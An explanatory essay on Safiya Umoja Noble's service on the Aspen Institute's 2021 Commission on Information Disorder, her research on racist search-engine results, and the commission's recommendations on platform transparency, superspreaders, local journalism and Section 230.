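# Safiya Umoja Noble and the Aspen Institute's Commission on Information Disorder

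## How the commission worked and what part Noble had in it

The Aspen Institute, a nonprofit based in Washington, convened the Commission on Information Disorder in 2021 to recommend what Americans could do about false and misleading information. The commission first met in April, and in November its three co-chairs published a final report with 15 recommendations to government, technology companies, news media and civil society. Safiya Umoja Noble, who studies how search engines and other digital systems reinforce racism, was one of the commissioners.

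Noble was then an associate professor of information studies and African American studies at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). She co-directed the university's Center for Critical Internet Inquiry, which she had co-founded, and had written *Algorithms of Oppression*, a book on racist and sexist bias in commercial search engines. UCLA's *Safiya U. Noble Selected to Aspen Institute Commission on Information Disorder* also lists a research post at the Oxford Internet Institute, a seat on an Oxford commission on AI and governance, and a place on the board of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which serves people vulnerable to online harassment. In September 2021, before the Aspen report was published, she became a MacArthur Fellow. The grant is $625,000 and unconditional, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Safiya Noble, Internet Studies and Digital Media Scholar* (2021).

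The institute announced the commission on 13 January 2021, ten weeks after the presidential election and one week after a crowd attacked the US Capitol. In the announcement, the Aspen Institute (2021) cited the attack as an example of the danger that disinformation campaigns pose offline. Chris Krebs, whom it had chosen as chair, also cited the pandemic and called disinformation a matter of life and death.

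The commission grew out of the Aspen Cybersecurity Group, a forum of officials and companies that dates from 2017. Six of the commission's first 18 members belonged to that group, but Noble did not. The January announcement did not mention race. By 24 March, when the Aspen Institute (2021) published the full list of members, the commission's subjects included the election, vaccine safety and the risk to communities of color, and Rashad Robinson, by then a co-chair, was calling the information crisis "a racial justice issue".

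The commission took its name from "information disorder", an umbrella term that Claire Wardle, a co-founder of the research nonprofit First Draft, uses for the social problems of misinformation, disinformation and malinformation. The Aspen Institute's *Commission on Information Disorder Final Report* (2021) defines misinformation as false or misleading information, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Disinformation is false or misleading information that someone creates or amplifies to mislead on purpose, for political, financial or social gain. Malinformation is true material that someone uses to cause harm.

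The Aspen Institute's *Commission on Information Disorder Interim Report* (2021), published in July, defined disinformation and misinformation more narrowly. Disinformation required an intent to cause harm, and misinformation covered only honest mistakes. Someone who sells fake cures just for the money, without wishing anyone harm, spreads disinformation under the November definition but arguably not under the July one. The commission also refers throughout its work to platforms, which are online services, such as social networks and search engines, that carry and rank other people's material.

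### Members and money

In January, Krebs was to recruit one co-chair, but the commission ended up with three co-chairs, Krebs, Katie Couric and Robinson. Couric is a journalist and was the first woman to anchor an American network's evening news alone. Krebs was the founding director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal agency that oversaw the security of the 2020 election. Krebs said President Trump fired him for saying that nobody had rigged it. Robinson was president of Color Of Change, a racial justice organization with more than seven million members.

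Another 15 commissioners joined them in March. Besides Noble, the academics were Kate Starbird, who studies online rumors during crises; Herb Lin, a cyber policy scholar; and Deb Roy, who had been Twitter's chief media scientist. Alex Stamos had been head of security at Facebook, and Yasmin Green worked at Jigsaw, a unit of Google. The group also included two politicians, Nevada's Democratic attorney general Aaron Ford and the former Republican congressman Will Hurd, and a free-speech lawyer, Jameel Jaffer. Kathryn Murdoch, Marla Blow and Prince Harry, who had co-founded the organization Archewell, came largely from philanthropy. Amanda Zamora was the publisher of The 19th, a nonprofit newsroom.

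The remaining two left before the commission finished. Sue Gordon, a former principal deputy director of national intelligence, and Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion and founder of the Renew Democracy Initiative, were still on the list in July, but neither is among the 16 people the institute named in November. They had probably left by 18 August, because the institute's caption to a group photograph of that day, on its *Meet the Commissioners* page, lists Ford as the only commissioner missing (though someone may have written the caption later). The institute's announcements give no reason for either departure. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* page still gives the count as 15 commissioners plus the co-chairs, above a list of only 13.

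Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the philanthropic organization of the founder of the classified-advertising site craigslist, paid for the whole commission. The Aspen Institute announced a new gift of $3.25 million from Newmark, which also supported other work on cybersecurity and technology policy, including $1 million for a training program called the Aspen Tech Policy Hub. The announcement has no separate figure for the commission. The commissioners were unpaid. Newmark belonged to the cybersecurity group that came up with the idea for the commission, and he attended the August meeting as an observer.

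### From April to November

Before the first meeting, staff at Aspen Digital, the institute's program on media and technology, asked people in the field what the commission should prioritize. More than 100 replied. The Aspen Institute (2021) reported that "trust" came up about twice as often as "social media", "government", "algorithms" or "extremism", which each had roughly a dozen mentions. This word count is thin evidence of what the field believed, because the answers were open-ended and even "trust" had only about two dozen mentions. Building trust still became one of the commission's priorities.

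The first meeting was due on 15 April, according to the Knight Institute's *Jaffer Named to New Aspen Institute Commission on Information Disorder*. The full commission then met every other week by video, discussing first the real-world effects of information disorder and then the responsibilities of government, private companies and civil society. Between meetings, members had more than 500 pages of articles, papers and reports to read, and could watch or listen to about ten hours of recorded talks by 25 experts, which the Aspen Institute put online for everyone. Noble gave none of the talks, though two were close to her field. Brandi Collins-Dexter spoke on anti-Black radicalization and disinformation, and Olivier Sylvain on advertising, algorithms and marginalized communities.

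Eight people also briefed the commissioners directly and took their questions. Three of the eight worked for platforms: Nathaniel Gleicher at Facebook, Yoel Roth at Twitter and Clement Wolf at Google. The same three sat among the commission's 11 unpaid technical advisors, whose job was to explain how the technology worked and to give advice on possible solutions when asked. The companies with most to lose from the recommendations therefore had people close to the deliberations, though as advisors and without a commissioner's seat. (Green, who did have a seat, worked for Google too.)

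The interim report appeared on 13 July, about a month later than planned. By then the commissioners had accepted that they could not cover everything. They looked for problems on which they had expertise or could get it, where a short-term recommendation might have an effect, and where longer study had to come before action. The Aspen Institute (2021) announced three priorities:

- **Reducing harms:** limiting the worst effects of disinformation, such as threats to public health and elections and the targeting of communities through hate speech, and dealing with the people who do most to spread it.
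- **Increasing transparency and understanding:** opening the platforms' practices to outside study. In the interim report the reasoning is that good regulation needs facts about how platforms work, and that even the companies do not fully grasp how their products shape public debate.
- **Building trust:** repairing confidence in the institutions that people rely on for facts, some of which had given the public good reason to withhold it.

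For each priority, the commission planned to examine business models and incentives, the public's ability to resist false claims, and the role of government. The Aspen Institute wanted lessons in spotting falsehoods only alongside measures against bad actors and systemic problems, because such lessons can put the burden on the people the falsehoods hurt.

After July the commissioners split into smaller working groups, which drafted the recommendations. In August most of the members met in Aspen, Colorado, where they considered which proposals would make a real difference, which would meet the most resistance, and from whom. Noble is in the front row of the group photograph. Over the following weeks the commissioners consulted outside experts again, individually and in groups, to refine each recommendation.

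Green and Jaffer described some of the commission's arguments at a conference shortly before the final report, in a conversation with Vivian Schiller, the head of Aspen Digital. In the transcript, Unfinished's *Mis- and disinformation will always exist in free democracies*, Green recalls that everyone wanted to tackle the most harmful misinformation but "we each had a different idea of what that was". Members kept asking what would give a proposal force. Jaffer said a remedy should not let officials decide what is true or give technology companies still more control over public debate. Schiller reported agreement that nobody can eradicate misinformation in a democracy and that the blame should not fall solely on those who receive it. None of the three mentioned Noble.

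### Who wrote the report

The institute released the final report, by Couric, Krebs and Robinson, on 15 November 2021. According to a note near the front, the commissioners contributed research, discussion and the working groups' drafts. They were in "broad alignment" on the insights and on the direction of the recommendations, but they did not have to endorse every one in full. The acknowledgements also credit the Aspen Digital team with help on the writing and list Kristine Gloria as the commission's writer. Several other people could therefore have revised a sentence that one commissioner drafted in a working group.

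The report often presents views as those of the whole group. In one passage, the commissioners conclude that new limits on harmful speech would probably censor valuable speech too, but no names or vote are given, so a reader cannot tell whether all 13 thought so or only most of them. In July the Aspen Institute had described the commission as representing the views of its members. The November note is narrower, and it is the one that applies to the final report.

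Lin's case shows that commissioners really could disagree with the report. Four days after its release, in *Statement from Herbert Lin*, he supported its general thrust but complained of a large gap. The recommendations dealt with reducing the flow of misinformation and helping people resist it, but had almost nothing for people who already believed it. Lin calculated from opinion polls that over 30 million potential voters thought someone had stolen the 2020 election from Trump, and he wished the commission had studied how to talk with them. In December he published a longer version, *On the Report of the Aspen Commission on Information Disorder*, on the website Lawfare. In it, Lin (2021) repeated the terms of authorship and added that the report should have paid more attention to the psychology of belief.

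### What the record shows of Noble

The co-chairs had promised to post supplementary statements from commissioners online. Lin's is the only one on the Aspen Institute's project page, *Commission on Information Disorder*. Noble may have had nothing to add, or no time to write a statement. Commissioners did not have to endorse every point, so the lack of a statement from her does not show whether she agreed with the whole report.

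No remarks by Noble about her service have turned up elsewhere either. UCLA's notice of her appointment doesn't quote her. The Aspen Institute's press release for the final report, *Commission on Information Disorder Makes Recommendations* (2021), quotes only the co-chairs, and the speakers at the institute's launch discussion were the co-chairs and Schiller. Noble was a commissioner from the March announcement to the November report and was in Aspen in August, but no public record shows which working group she joined or which drafts she shaped.

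The report's passages on race may not be Noble's work. Race was her subject, but it was also Robinson's, and Robinson was one of the report's three authors.

Before the commission existed, Noble spoke about disinformation in a discussion that Prince Harry and his wife Meghan hosted for TIME in the autumn of 2020. She argued that platforms amplify hate and disinformation against targeted communities, and that the harm carries over into how people behave offline. She also called the technology companies "foxes guarding the henhouse". These remarks suggest what views she brought to the commission a few months later, but not how she acted on them there.

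She also had ties to two of its members. Noble sat on the board of Robinson's Color Of Change, and the Archewell Foundation, which Prince Harry co-founded, gave money to that organization and to Noble's center at UCLA in 2022, according to Color Of Change's *Prince Harry and Meghan Markle Join in COC’s Efforts* (January 2023). The biographies that UCLA and the Aspen Institute published in 2021 do not mention the board seat, so Noble may have joined the board after the commission finished. If she joined earlier, that would show only that she and Robinson already worked together, not that she wrote any of the report.

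## How Noble explains racialized misinformation, and what the report says about race

Noble's account of racialized misinformation, meaning false or misleading claims about a racial group or aimed at one, starts with search engines. Advertising and popularity shape the ranking of search results, but people take the results for neutral fact, so old racist ideas can reappear there and seem as authoritative as a reference work.

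Noble first made the argument in her doctoral dissertation at the University of Illinois. *Searching for black girls* (Noble, 2012) examined what Google returned for phrases such as "Black girls" and traced the results to stereotypes from older mass media. Some faculty members told her the research wasn't real, saying that algorithms are just math and math can't be racist. Noble, who had worked in marketing and advertising for more than a decade, told Vogue Singapore she replied that people were encoding their values in the math.

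### How a search engine passes on old ideas

People's trust in search engines is well documented, at least for the years Noble studied. Noble (2018), in *Algorithms of Oppression*, cites a 2012 Pew survey in which 73 percent of search engine users said that most or all of what they found was accurate and trustworthy. Pew also found that 62 percent did not know the difference between paid and unpaid results. Noble told Adams (2021), in *How Google Search Can Serve Up Racist Results*, that part of this trust comes from everyday use. A search engine gets the mall's closing time right, which people can check, so they also trust the first page of results on a contested social question.

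Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, modeled their original ranking method, PageRank, on academic citation, giving a page more weight if many other pages link to it. Noble objects that a link, like a citation, doesn't show whether the person who made it accepts or rejects the source. A scholarly paper also normally passes peer review before anyone cites it, while a web page needs no review before others link to it.

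Money is also part of Noble's explanation. Advertisers bid for keywords and pay Google when someone clicks, and a separate industry, search engine optimization, adjusts pages and links so that its clients rise in the unpaid results. Brin and Page had warned as graduate students that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". Noble argues that Google's advertising business influences even the unpaid ranking. That is harder to establish, since Google keeps its formula secret and has long denied that buying ads improves a site's unpaid rank. Most of her argument doesn't depend on this claim, because anyone with enough money or people can move the results, and a minority group usually has less money and fewer people.

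Her best-known example dates from 2011, when she was looking for something to do with her stepdaughter and the girl's cousins. She searched for "Black girls" and got a page of pornography, though she had not typed "porn" or "sex". On a results page she saved that September, half of the first ten results were sexualized. Three were blogs about Black women's social or cultural life, and one was for Black Girls, a British band of white men.

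The ranking was misleading even if none of those pages stated anything false, because it presented pornography as the main thing to know about Black girls. Noble connects this with a stereotype from slavery of Black women as sexually insatiable. She argues that Google cannot defend the ranking as what most people wanted, because the searcher had not asked for pornography and Black girls searching for themselves would always be outnumbered.

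Google later fixed the results for that search, but in 2020 researchers found that its advertising platform still linked "Black girls", "Latina girls" and "Asian girls" to adult content (Asher-Schapiro, 2020, *'Algorithms of oppression'*). The company has sometimes described offensive results as outside its control. When a search for "Jew" brought up antisemitic pages, Google posted an explanation and suggested searching for "Jewish people" instead. Noble points out that Google was already filtering neo-Nazi sites in France and Germany to comply with local law.

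The book relies on a handful of searches from 2009 to 2015, and Noble warned that the results would have changed by the time anyone read it. Her examples show that these failures happened, but not how common they were. Similar failures still occur. *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups* (Tangermann and Christian, August 2026) reported that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries it generates above the search results, were giving overtly racist answers. A summary from Google itself arguably carries more authority than a link to another site.

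Chatbots may be less of a problem than search engines. In *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, Huo (2026) describes a test that used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, but AI summaries above search results did worse. Because the test covered foreign propaganda, it offers only weak evidence of how these systems handle race.

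Noble doubts that companies built to sell advertising can fix the problem. She told Education Week's *Classroom Technology Q&A* (2018) that she would rather see investment in non-commercial search tools curated by teachers, librarians and subject experts. She considered the idea no more controversial than the Library of Congress.

### Dylann Roof's search

In June 2015 Dylann Roof murdered nine Black worshippers at Emanuel A.M.E. Church in Charleston, South Carolina. He wrote in a manifesto that the case of Trayvon Martin, a Black teenager shot dead by a neighborhood watch volunteer, led him to search Google for "black on White crime." He said the first site he came to belonged to the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white supremacist group, and that he found page after page there of murders of white people by Black people. He wrote that he had "never been the same since that day."

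Noble (2017) points out that Roof's search did not show him FBI statistics, according to which white people commit most of the violence against white Americans and Black people commit most of the violence against Black Americans. It also did not lead him to historians of race or to books on the origins of the myth of Black criminality. The site he described could have misled him even if every murder on it was real, because a long list of one kind of crime doesn't show how common that crime is, and checking each story would not have corrected that impression.

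Nobody can confirm what Roof saw, because court documents date the search only to around 2013 and no public archive keeps old search rankings. NPR ran the same search in December 2016 and January 2017, and WGBH's *What Happened When Dylann Roof Asked Google for Information About Race* (2017) gives the results. Google's top suggestion after "black on" was "black on white crime". The top five results included two white supremacist publications, and the first page also linked to a neo-Nazi forum. The Council of Conservative Citizens did not appear. Google told NPR that it did not endorse such sites, that search reflected what was on the internet, and that it removed results only in limited cases such as illegal content.

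NPR's test supports Noble's main point about search, that an ordinary-looking phrase could bring up white supremacist propaganda on the first page with nothing to warn the reader. The test can't show how the propaganda affected Roof, and other people presumably saw similar results without killing anyone. The account of his conversion comes from Roof himself, and his lawyer had a reason to repeat it to the jury. Noble told Adams that the phrase tends to appear on white supremacist sites, so Roof may have picked it up from people who already held those views.

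Noble has made both stronger and weaker versions of the claim. In the 2021 interview she said the case showed that Google Search had radicalized Roof. But *Dylann Roof’s Fateful Google Search*, Pacific Standard's review of her book, says she does not necessarily assume that better results would have prevented the massacre. The weaker version is easier to defend. To test the stronger one, researchers would have to show different rankings to people who began with similar views. The closest evidence in Noble's book is a study by Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson, which found that manipulating search rankings could shift voters' preferences. Three quarters of the participants did not notice the manipulation. But choosing a candidate is very different from adopting an ideology of racial hatred or acting on it.

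### What the co-chairs wrote about race

In the Aspen commission's final report, the co-chairs call disinformation a symptom and "complex structural inequities" the disease. These inequities include racism, income inequality and corruption, which people exploit when they spread false claims. The co-chairs also distinguish between the audience for a falsehood and its subject. Someone may send Black voters a false voting date to keep them at home, or tell white voters a lie about Muslims, who are then the victims of a campaign they may never see.

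A third idea in the report is that disinformation often gives people "permission to believe things they were already predisposed to believe", but does not create racism. Roof may be an example, if he went looking for what he found. The co-chairs conclude that reducing the supply of falsehoods won't be enough while people still want them. They cite no study to support the idea of permission. Roof's case can't show whether that idea or Noble's stronger claim is right, because his views before the search are unknown.

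Noble and the co-chairs agree that racism is older than the internet and that technical fixes will not end it. Noble still puts technology alongside other systems of power. In September, Harriot (2026) interviewed her in *Is A.I. Going to Murder Us?* about whether AI is a bigger threat than capitalism, white supremacy or authoritarianism. Harriot summarized her answer as "we might not have to choose".

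Noble studies search rankings, which can mislead even when each page is accurate, while the commission's co-chairs put special emphasis on false claims in fields such as health and elections, where professional bodies can judge accuracy. No such body exists to judge what a search for "Black girls" should return. The co-chairs list the targeting of communities among the worst harms, but their method is better suited to false claims about vaccines than to degrading search results.

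The report cites Noble's dissertation once, in a passage on advertising as a business model, beside books by Lisa Nakamura, Wendy Hui Kyong Chun and Siva Vaidhyanathan. It describes her work as about "social systems of power and how they are embedded in technology practices". The dissertation's abstract has almost the same phrase, so the wording probably came from there. It doesn't follow that Noble wrote the passage or that her ideas shaped the passages on race.

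The emphasis in those passages could just as well have come from Robinson, or from the recorded talks by Collins-Dexter and Sylvain. Similar ideas were also common among researchers by then.

### A new crisis or an old one

Three months before the report came out, Kuo and Marwick (2021), in *Critical disinformation studies*, argued that talk of a new crisis of truth ignores history, because it assumes that Americans agreed on the facts until social media divided them. They point out that white newspapers long portrayed Black people as dangerous criminals, while the Black press reported what those papers left out. During the Second World War, the press lent credence to the government's claim that Japanese Americans were a security threat, which helped justify their mass incarceration. In the 1990s, the myth of the Black "superpredator" justified a huge expansion of prisons. Kuo and Marwick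 also object to describing disinformation as pollution in a healthy system, because this implies that the system was healthy before.

The co-chairs open their main discussion with "We are in a crisis of trust and truth", which is close to the view Kuo and Marwick criticize. Later in the report, though, the co-chairs write that groups have used disinformation to their advantage throughout American history, and mention slavery, the treatment of Indigenous peoples and the internment of Japanese Americans.

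These two accounts are hard to combine in the report's passage on norms. There the co-chairs say that society used to discourage public lying, and that the norms have weakened over the last two decades. Kuo and Marwick's examples suggest that the old norms did little to stop lies about Black or Japanese Americans. Both things could be true. Politicians may once have paid a higher price for some lies while paying nothing for racist ones. In that case, restoring the old norms would not help the communities that the co-chairs most want to protect, who would need new ones. (The co-chairs do allow for new norms as well as restored ones.)

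Kuo and Marwick argue that history gives some communities good reasons to distrust government and the media, and the co-chairs say much the same. If so, trying to restore people's trust in institutions without also changing the institutions would mean asking the wrong people to change.

### The evidence of unequal harm

The co-chairs say that certain communities suffer a greater share of the harm from false information, citing in part a 2020 article by Jessica Jaiswal and colleagues about mistrust during the COVID-19 pandemic. The article, a five-page commentary drawing lessons from AIDS denialism, argues that inequality causes mistrust, which allows false claims to take hold. This is a reason to expect unequal harm, but the article does not measure how much harm each group suffered.

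The report's other main piece of evidence is the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2019 finding that Russian operatives interfering in the 2016 election targeted no group of Americans more than African Americans. This is good evidence of whom the Russians wanted to reach, but it doesn't show that the targeting did harm. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023), in the journal *Nature Communications*, linked survey answers to people's Twitter feeds and found that 1 percent of users accounted for 70 percent of exposures to the Russian accounts. Exposure was highest among strong Republicans, and the researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. Their result weakens the case that the targeting did harm, but it doesn't settle whether Black Americans were harmed, because the study covered only Twitter and much of the Russian material for Black audiences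 was on Facebook and Instagram.

In a newer study in *PNAS Nexus*, Marisa Abrajano and colleagues (2024) found that Latinos who relied on Spanish-language social media for news were more likely to believe false political stories than those who used English-language social media. This is a correlation, so Spanish-language social media may not be the cause. URL Media's *Is It Real?* (2026) describes fake encounters with immigration agents and fictional scenes from Latino history that spread online every day without warnings from the platforms. These reports show what is circulating among Latinos, but not whether Latinos are worse off than other groups.

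A false claim can also do more damage to people who are already at risk. Kuo and Marwick cite Collins-Dexter's argument that medical falsehoods in Black online spaces compounded an already disproportionate risk of death from COVID-19. This is probably the best argument that the harm is unequal, since it holds even if every group believes falsehoods at the same rate. Age matters as well as race. The co-chairs name older people as more susceptible and cite a study in which age predicted the sharing of false news on Facebook better than politics did.

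### Three recommendations and what became of them

The co-chairs' "truth and transformation" recommendation follows most directly from the idea of disinformation as a symptom. They endorse efforts to expose how false stories have sustained inequality, and offer as a model the Truth, Racial Healing and Transformation framework, which the W.K. Kellogg Foundation launched in 2016. Communities that use it hold public sessions on the history and present effects of racism, then work on healing and relationships between groups. The hope is that people who trust one another will be harder to divide with lies. The co-chairs want government and companies to support this work, and want it to include rural and working-class white Americans who feel ignored. They set no budget or deadline and cite no test of whether such sessions make people less likely to believe falsehoods.

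Representative Barbara Lee proposed a national commission on this model in 2020 and 2021, but Congress never adopted it. In January 2025 President Trump ordered an end to diversity programs across the federal government, and in March he ordered the removal of "improper ideology" from the Smithsonian museums. By then dozens of colleges had set up centers on the Kellogg model, so the work had a base outside government.

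The co-chairs ask platforms and news organizations to hire, keep and promote a wider range of people, and to publish regular figures on workforce diversity. They argue that homogeneous teams miss the harm their decisions do to others. Noble had told Asher-Schapiro a year earlier that more diversity would help designers see flaws but would not erase the harm. That fits her wider argument, because a more diverse staff would still work for a company that depends on advertising. She also complained that Silicon Valley promised every year to become more diverse and did not improve.

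Google and Meta have since scaled back their diversity efforts. In the same 2020 article, a Google vice president said the company was "committed to making diversity, equity, and inclusion part of everything we do". In February 2025, Google ended its targets for hiring from underrepresented groups, and its parent company, Alphabet, dropped a nearly identical sentence from its annual report. Meta had told its staff a month earlier that it was ending its main diversity programs.

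The third recommendation is long-term investment in local journalism, especially outlets that people of color own and run. The co-chairs cite a count of 2,100 newspapers lost between 2004 and 2018, and a California study in which places with fewer reporters had fewer candidates for mayor and fewer voters. The study links local news to civic life, but not directly to belief in falsehoods. The co-chairs wanted local journalism to receive more money from philanthropy and a share of state taxes on digital advertising. They also backed the Local Journalism Sustainability Act, a bill in Congress that offered up to $250 in tax credits to people who subscribed or donated to local news, and wanted the bill to favor locally owned outlets.

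The Aspen Institute's report comes closest to Noble's remedy here. She had told Adams that fair taxes on the technology sector could pay for high-quality education, and that institutions of news and knowledge should be able to compete with advertising companies. The co-chairs could have got the idea of a tax elsewhere, since Maryland had already passed one on digital advertising in February 2021.

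Four days after the report appeared, the House passed a version of the bill's tax credit for newsroom wages in a larger spending package. The Senate did not pass the credit, and the original bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2023. New York and Illinois adopted their own credits for newsroom jobs in 2024. The co-chairs had said public radio was holding steady, but in July 2025 Congress withdrew $1.1 billion from public broadcasting. Small rural and tribal stations, which serve some of the communities the recommendation was meant to help, depended most on that money.

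## How the report proposed to hold platforms accountable

The local journalism proposal was one of 15 recommendations, which the Aspen Institute grouped under three aims.

To increase transparency, Congress should:

1. protect journalists and researchers who study platforms, and give qualified academics access to some private data
2. make platforms publish data on high-reach content, meaning posts that they show to large audiences without taking payment for it
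3. make platforms disclose how they moderate posts, and keep an archive of what they remove
4. make platforms disclose every ad and paid post

To build trust, government, companies and civil society should:

5. support work that exposes how falsehoods have sustained inequality
6. develop online spaces that help people talk across divides
7. diversify the staff of platforms and newsrooms
8. invest in local journalism
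9. create social and professional consequences for people who abuse the public's trust
10. improve election security and voters' confidence in it

To reduce harms:

11. the White House should adopt a single strategy against disinformation
12. Congress should create a Public Restoration Fund for education, research and local institutions
13. platforms should give users better tools for judging what they read
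14. platforms should penalize superspreaders, which are influential accounts that repeatedly spread harmful false information
15. Congress should narrow Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from most civil liability for what their users post

### What the First Amendment left open

None of the report's 15 recommendations would ban false statements, because the First Amendment protects most of them from government punishment. The Supreme Court allows laws against narrow categories of speech, such as defamation and fraud, but has refused to add falsehood in general to them. In 2012 it struck down a law against lying about military medals. The co-chairs also accept that a free society has no "arbiters of truth".

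In the Unfinished conversation, Jaffer cautioned that a law letting officials suppress misinformation would pass from one president to the next, and that the Obama and Trump justice departments might have read it very differently. He noted that the law already punishes some lies, such as consumer fraud, and saw transparency rules as the easiest place to start.

The co-chairs want Congress to compel disclosure and change the liability rules, but they leave it to the platforms to act against people who keep spreading lawful falsehoods. This is probably because the First Amendment restrains the government but not private companies, which may remove lawful posts.

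### Letting outsiders see inside

Researchers often study platforms with software that automatically collects public posts, though the companies' terms of service generally forbid this. In August 2021 Facebook cited its terms when it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political ads. Jaffer, whose institute represented the researchers, granted that such terms make some sense. Facebook had been under pressure to restrict data collection since the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data on millions of users. But Jaffer objected that the platforms now decide who may investigate them.

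The co-chairs want Congress to protect people who collect public data to inform the public, as long as they respect users' privacy and don't endanger the platform. The Knight Institute had asked Facebook in 2018 to adopt such a "safe harbor" voluntarily, and more than 200 researchers backed the idea, but Facebook declined. Congress would have to decide who counts as a researcher, which is difficult because Cambridge Analytica got its data from an academic. The law would also have to do more than protect researchers from lawsuits. Facebook stopped the NYU team by disabling accounts, so the law would have to limit that power too.

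A separate rule would require platforms to share some private data with qualified academics. Congress, or a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), would decide who gets which data and on what conditions. The Aspen Institute's final report is inconsistent about who qualifies. The recommendation mentions only academic researchers, but the summary beneath it adds "any government agency or regulatory or investigative body". Under that wording, the police could arguably request private data about the communities the co-chairs want to protect.

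The data on high-reach content would be open to everyone. Each platform would publish, perhaps daily, its most widely seen posts, the accounts that spread them, and basic figures on the audience's location and demographics. The co-chairs compare this with radio and television, where anyone can tune in to what a mass audience hears.

If the threshold for including a post is a number of viewers, the archive will miss a lie that reaches most people in a small community. The co-chairs suggest that a post could also qualify through high reach within a particular group. This would solve the problem, but the platform would have to sort its users into groups, possibly by race. The archive would also leave out private messages.

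The report proposes that platforms publish their moderation rules, the instructions they give to moderators, and statistics on how the rules work in practice. Platforms would also explain each removal to the user concerned. The co-chairs cite the *Wall Street Journal*'s discovery in September 2021 that Facebook exempted some prominent accounts from its rules. Platforms would keep removed posts for a limited time, so that authorized researchers could check the decisions or find evidence of human rights abuses. The co-chairs quote a design by Joan Donovan and Gabrielle Lim that would restrict such an archive to public posts about significant events and record whether a person or a machine flagged each one.

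An archive like this would hold some of the most harmful material on the internet, so a leak could be serious. The disclosure rules also face a constitutional problem. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required platforms to report how they moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation, because it probably compelled them to speak on controversial subjects. A federal law with similar wording could be blocked for the same reason.

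For advertising, the co-chairs adopt a proposal by Laura Edelson, Jason Chuang and Erika Franklin Fowler. Platforms would send the FTC every ad in a standard format, along with how many times users saw it, how the advertiser targeted it, and aggregate data on who received it. The FTC would put everything in one public repository. At the time, no ad platform gave researchers information about all its ads.

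The repository would work less well for payments made outside the platform, because a platform can't report a payment it doesn't know about. In 2021, for example, a marketing agency called Fazze offered social media stars money to spread false claims about COVID-19 vaccines. The co-chairs acknowledge this problem but don't offer a solution.

### Penalties for superspreaders

The co-chairs cite research finding that a small number of accounts produce much of the misinformation online, including a "dirty dozen" who spread falsehoods about COVID-19. They also object that platforms often treated politicians and other prominent people more leniently than everyone else. They want stricter standards for accounts with more influence.

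A platform would first identify influential accounts by their audience, their owner's profession or their verified status. It would then count violations and respond with a warning, then a temporary suspension and finally a permanent one, with a right of appeal. It could also cut off an account's income, or hold a repeat offender's new posts until a moderator had checked them. Websites would face similar penalties. The co-chairs cite Natural News, a conspiracy site that Facebook banned twice but whose articles kept circulating because it moved to new web addresses.

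Only the platforms would enforce these proposals, and they profit from popular accounts. These private companies would also have to decide what is false, which is hardest when people spread a claim by "just asking questions". The co-chairs suggest judging the pattern over many posts instead of each post alone. That would catch some evasive accounts, but it could also punish people who repeatedly raise honest doubts. The high-reach archive would at least let outsiders check whether a platform applied its rules evenly.

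### The two changes to Section 230

Congress passed Section 230 after two court decisions in the 1990s suggested that an online service risked more liability by moderating users' posts than by leaving them alone. Under the law, a service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. A separate clause, which the co-chairs would leave in place, protects good-faith decisions to remove material.

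The report's first proposed change would end platforms' immunity for ads and posts that someone pays to promote. Platforms would then have the same liability for ads as newspapers and television networks do. The change would not cover paid subscriptions, such as Netflix.

The second proposal would end immunity for product features and recommendation algorithms, including suggestions of friends, groups or what to watch next. The co-chairs cite *Herrick v. Grindr*, in which a man used a dating app to impersonate and harass his former partner, and *Force v. Facebook*, in which victims of Hamas attacks said that Facebook's algorithms had promoted the group. Both suits failed because of Section 230. The co-chairs complain that courts usually dismiss such cases before the company has to hand over evidence, so the public never learns what part the platform played.

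A platform that loses immunity is liable only if the claimant proves that the platform broke a law. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), for example, the family of a man killed by the Islamic State sued over the group's use of social media. The Supreme Court found that the family had no valid claim under the anti-terrorism law, so it did not need to decide what Section 230 protects.

This limits what either change could do about disinformation. In written testimony, Nadine Farid Johnson (2026) told a Senate committee that the First Amendment would protect platforms from liability for most harmful speech even if Section 230 were repealed. A false claim that a vaccine is dangerous, for example, usually defames nobody and gives readers no grounds to sue.

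### Would platforms remove too much?

Farid Johnson, the Knight Institute's policy director, argues that a platform without immunity would delete anything that might get it sued. It cannot check millions of accusations, so it would take down true ones along with false ones, including those against officials and powerful companies. The co-chairs had reached a similar conclusion about new limits on speech. They answer that the two changes are narrow, since platforms would keep their immunity for ordinary users' posts, and that newspapers already take responsibility for the ads they print.

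That is a fairly good answer for advertising, where the platform takes money and can review the ad first. But Techdirt's *High Profile Commission On Disinformation Unable To Solve Disinformation* (2021) objects that the cost would fall on small businesses that depend on cheap online ads, and that only Google and Facebook could take the risk of carrying them. Techdirt also found little evidence that paid ads drive disinformation. The co-chairs' main figure, that more than 1,000 brands advertised on 160 websites carrying election misinformation, is not evidence that they do, because the falsehoods were on the websites and not in the ads.

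The answer is weaker for recommendations, because a social media feed is largely a list of them. A platform that feared liability for recommending a post might stop showing it. Few people would then see the post, even though the platform would still be immune from liability for hosting it.

### Can a recommendation be separated from the post?

Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Apply Equally To Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026) opposes treating recommendations differently from the content they recommend. Someone who sues over a recommended video is usually complaining about what was in the video, and would not have sued if the algorithm had recommended cooking lessons. Techdirt expects that suits over recommendations would fail anyway, but only after costs that large companies could survive and small sites could not. It also considers a recommendation an opinion about what someone might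 like, which the First Amendment protects.

In *Sunset and Renew*, Stanger, Lanier and Tang reply that the law should protect human speech but not "algorithmic virality". A person who posts a lie to 50 followers is speaking, but the company's system spreads the lie to 5 million strangers.

The First Amendment argument can also work against the platforms. If a recommendation is the company's own speech, Section 230 arguably doesn't cover it, because the law protects only information that someone else provides. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* makes the converse point that an algorithm that merely passes on what users post is less likely to count as the company's speech, but more likely to fall under Section 230.

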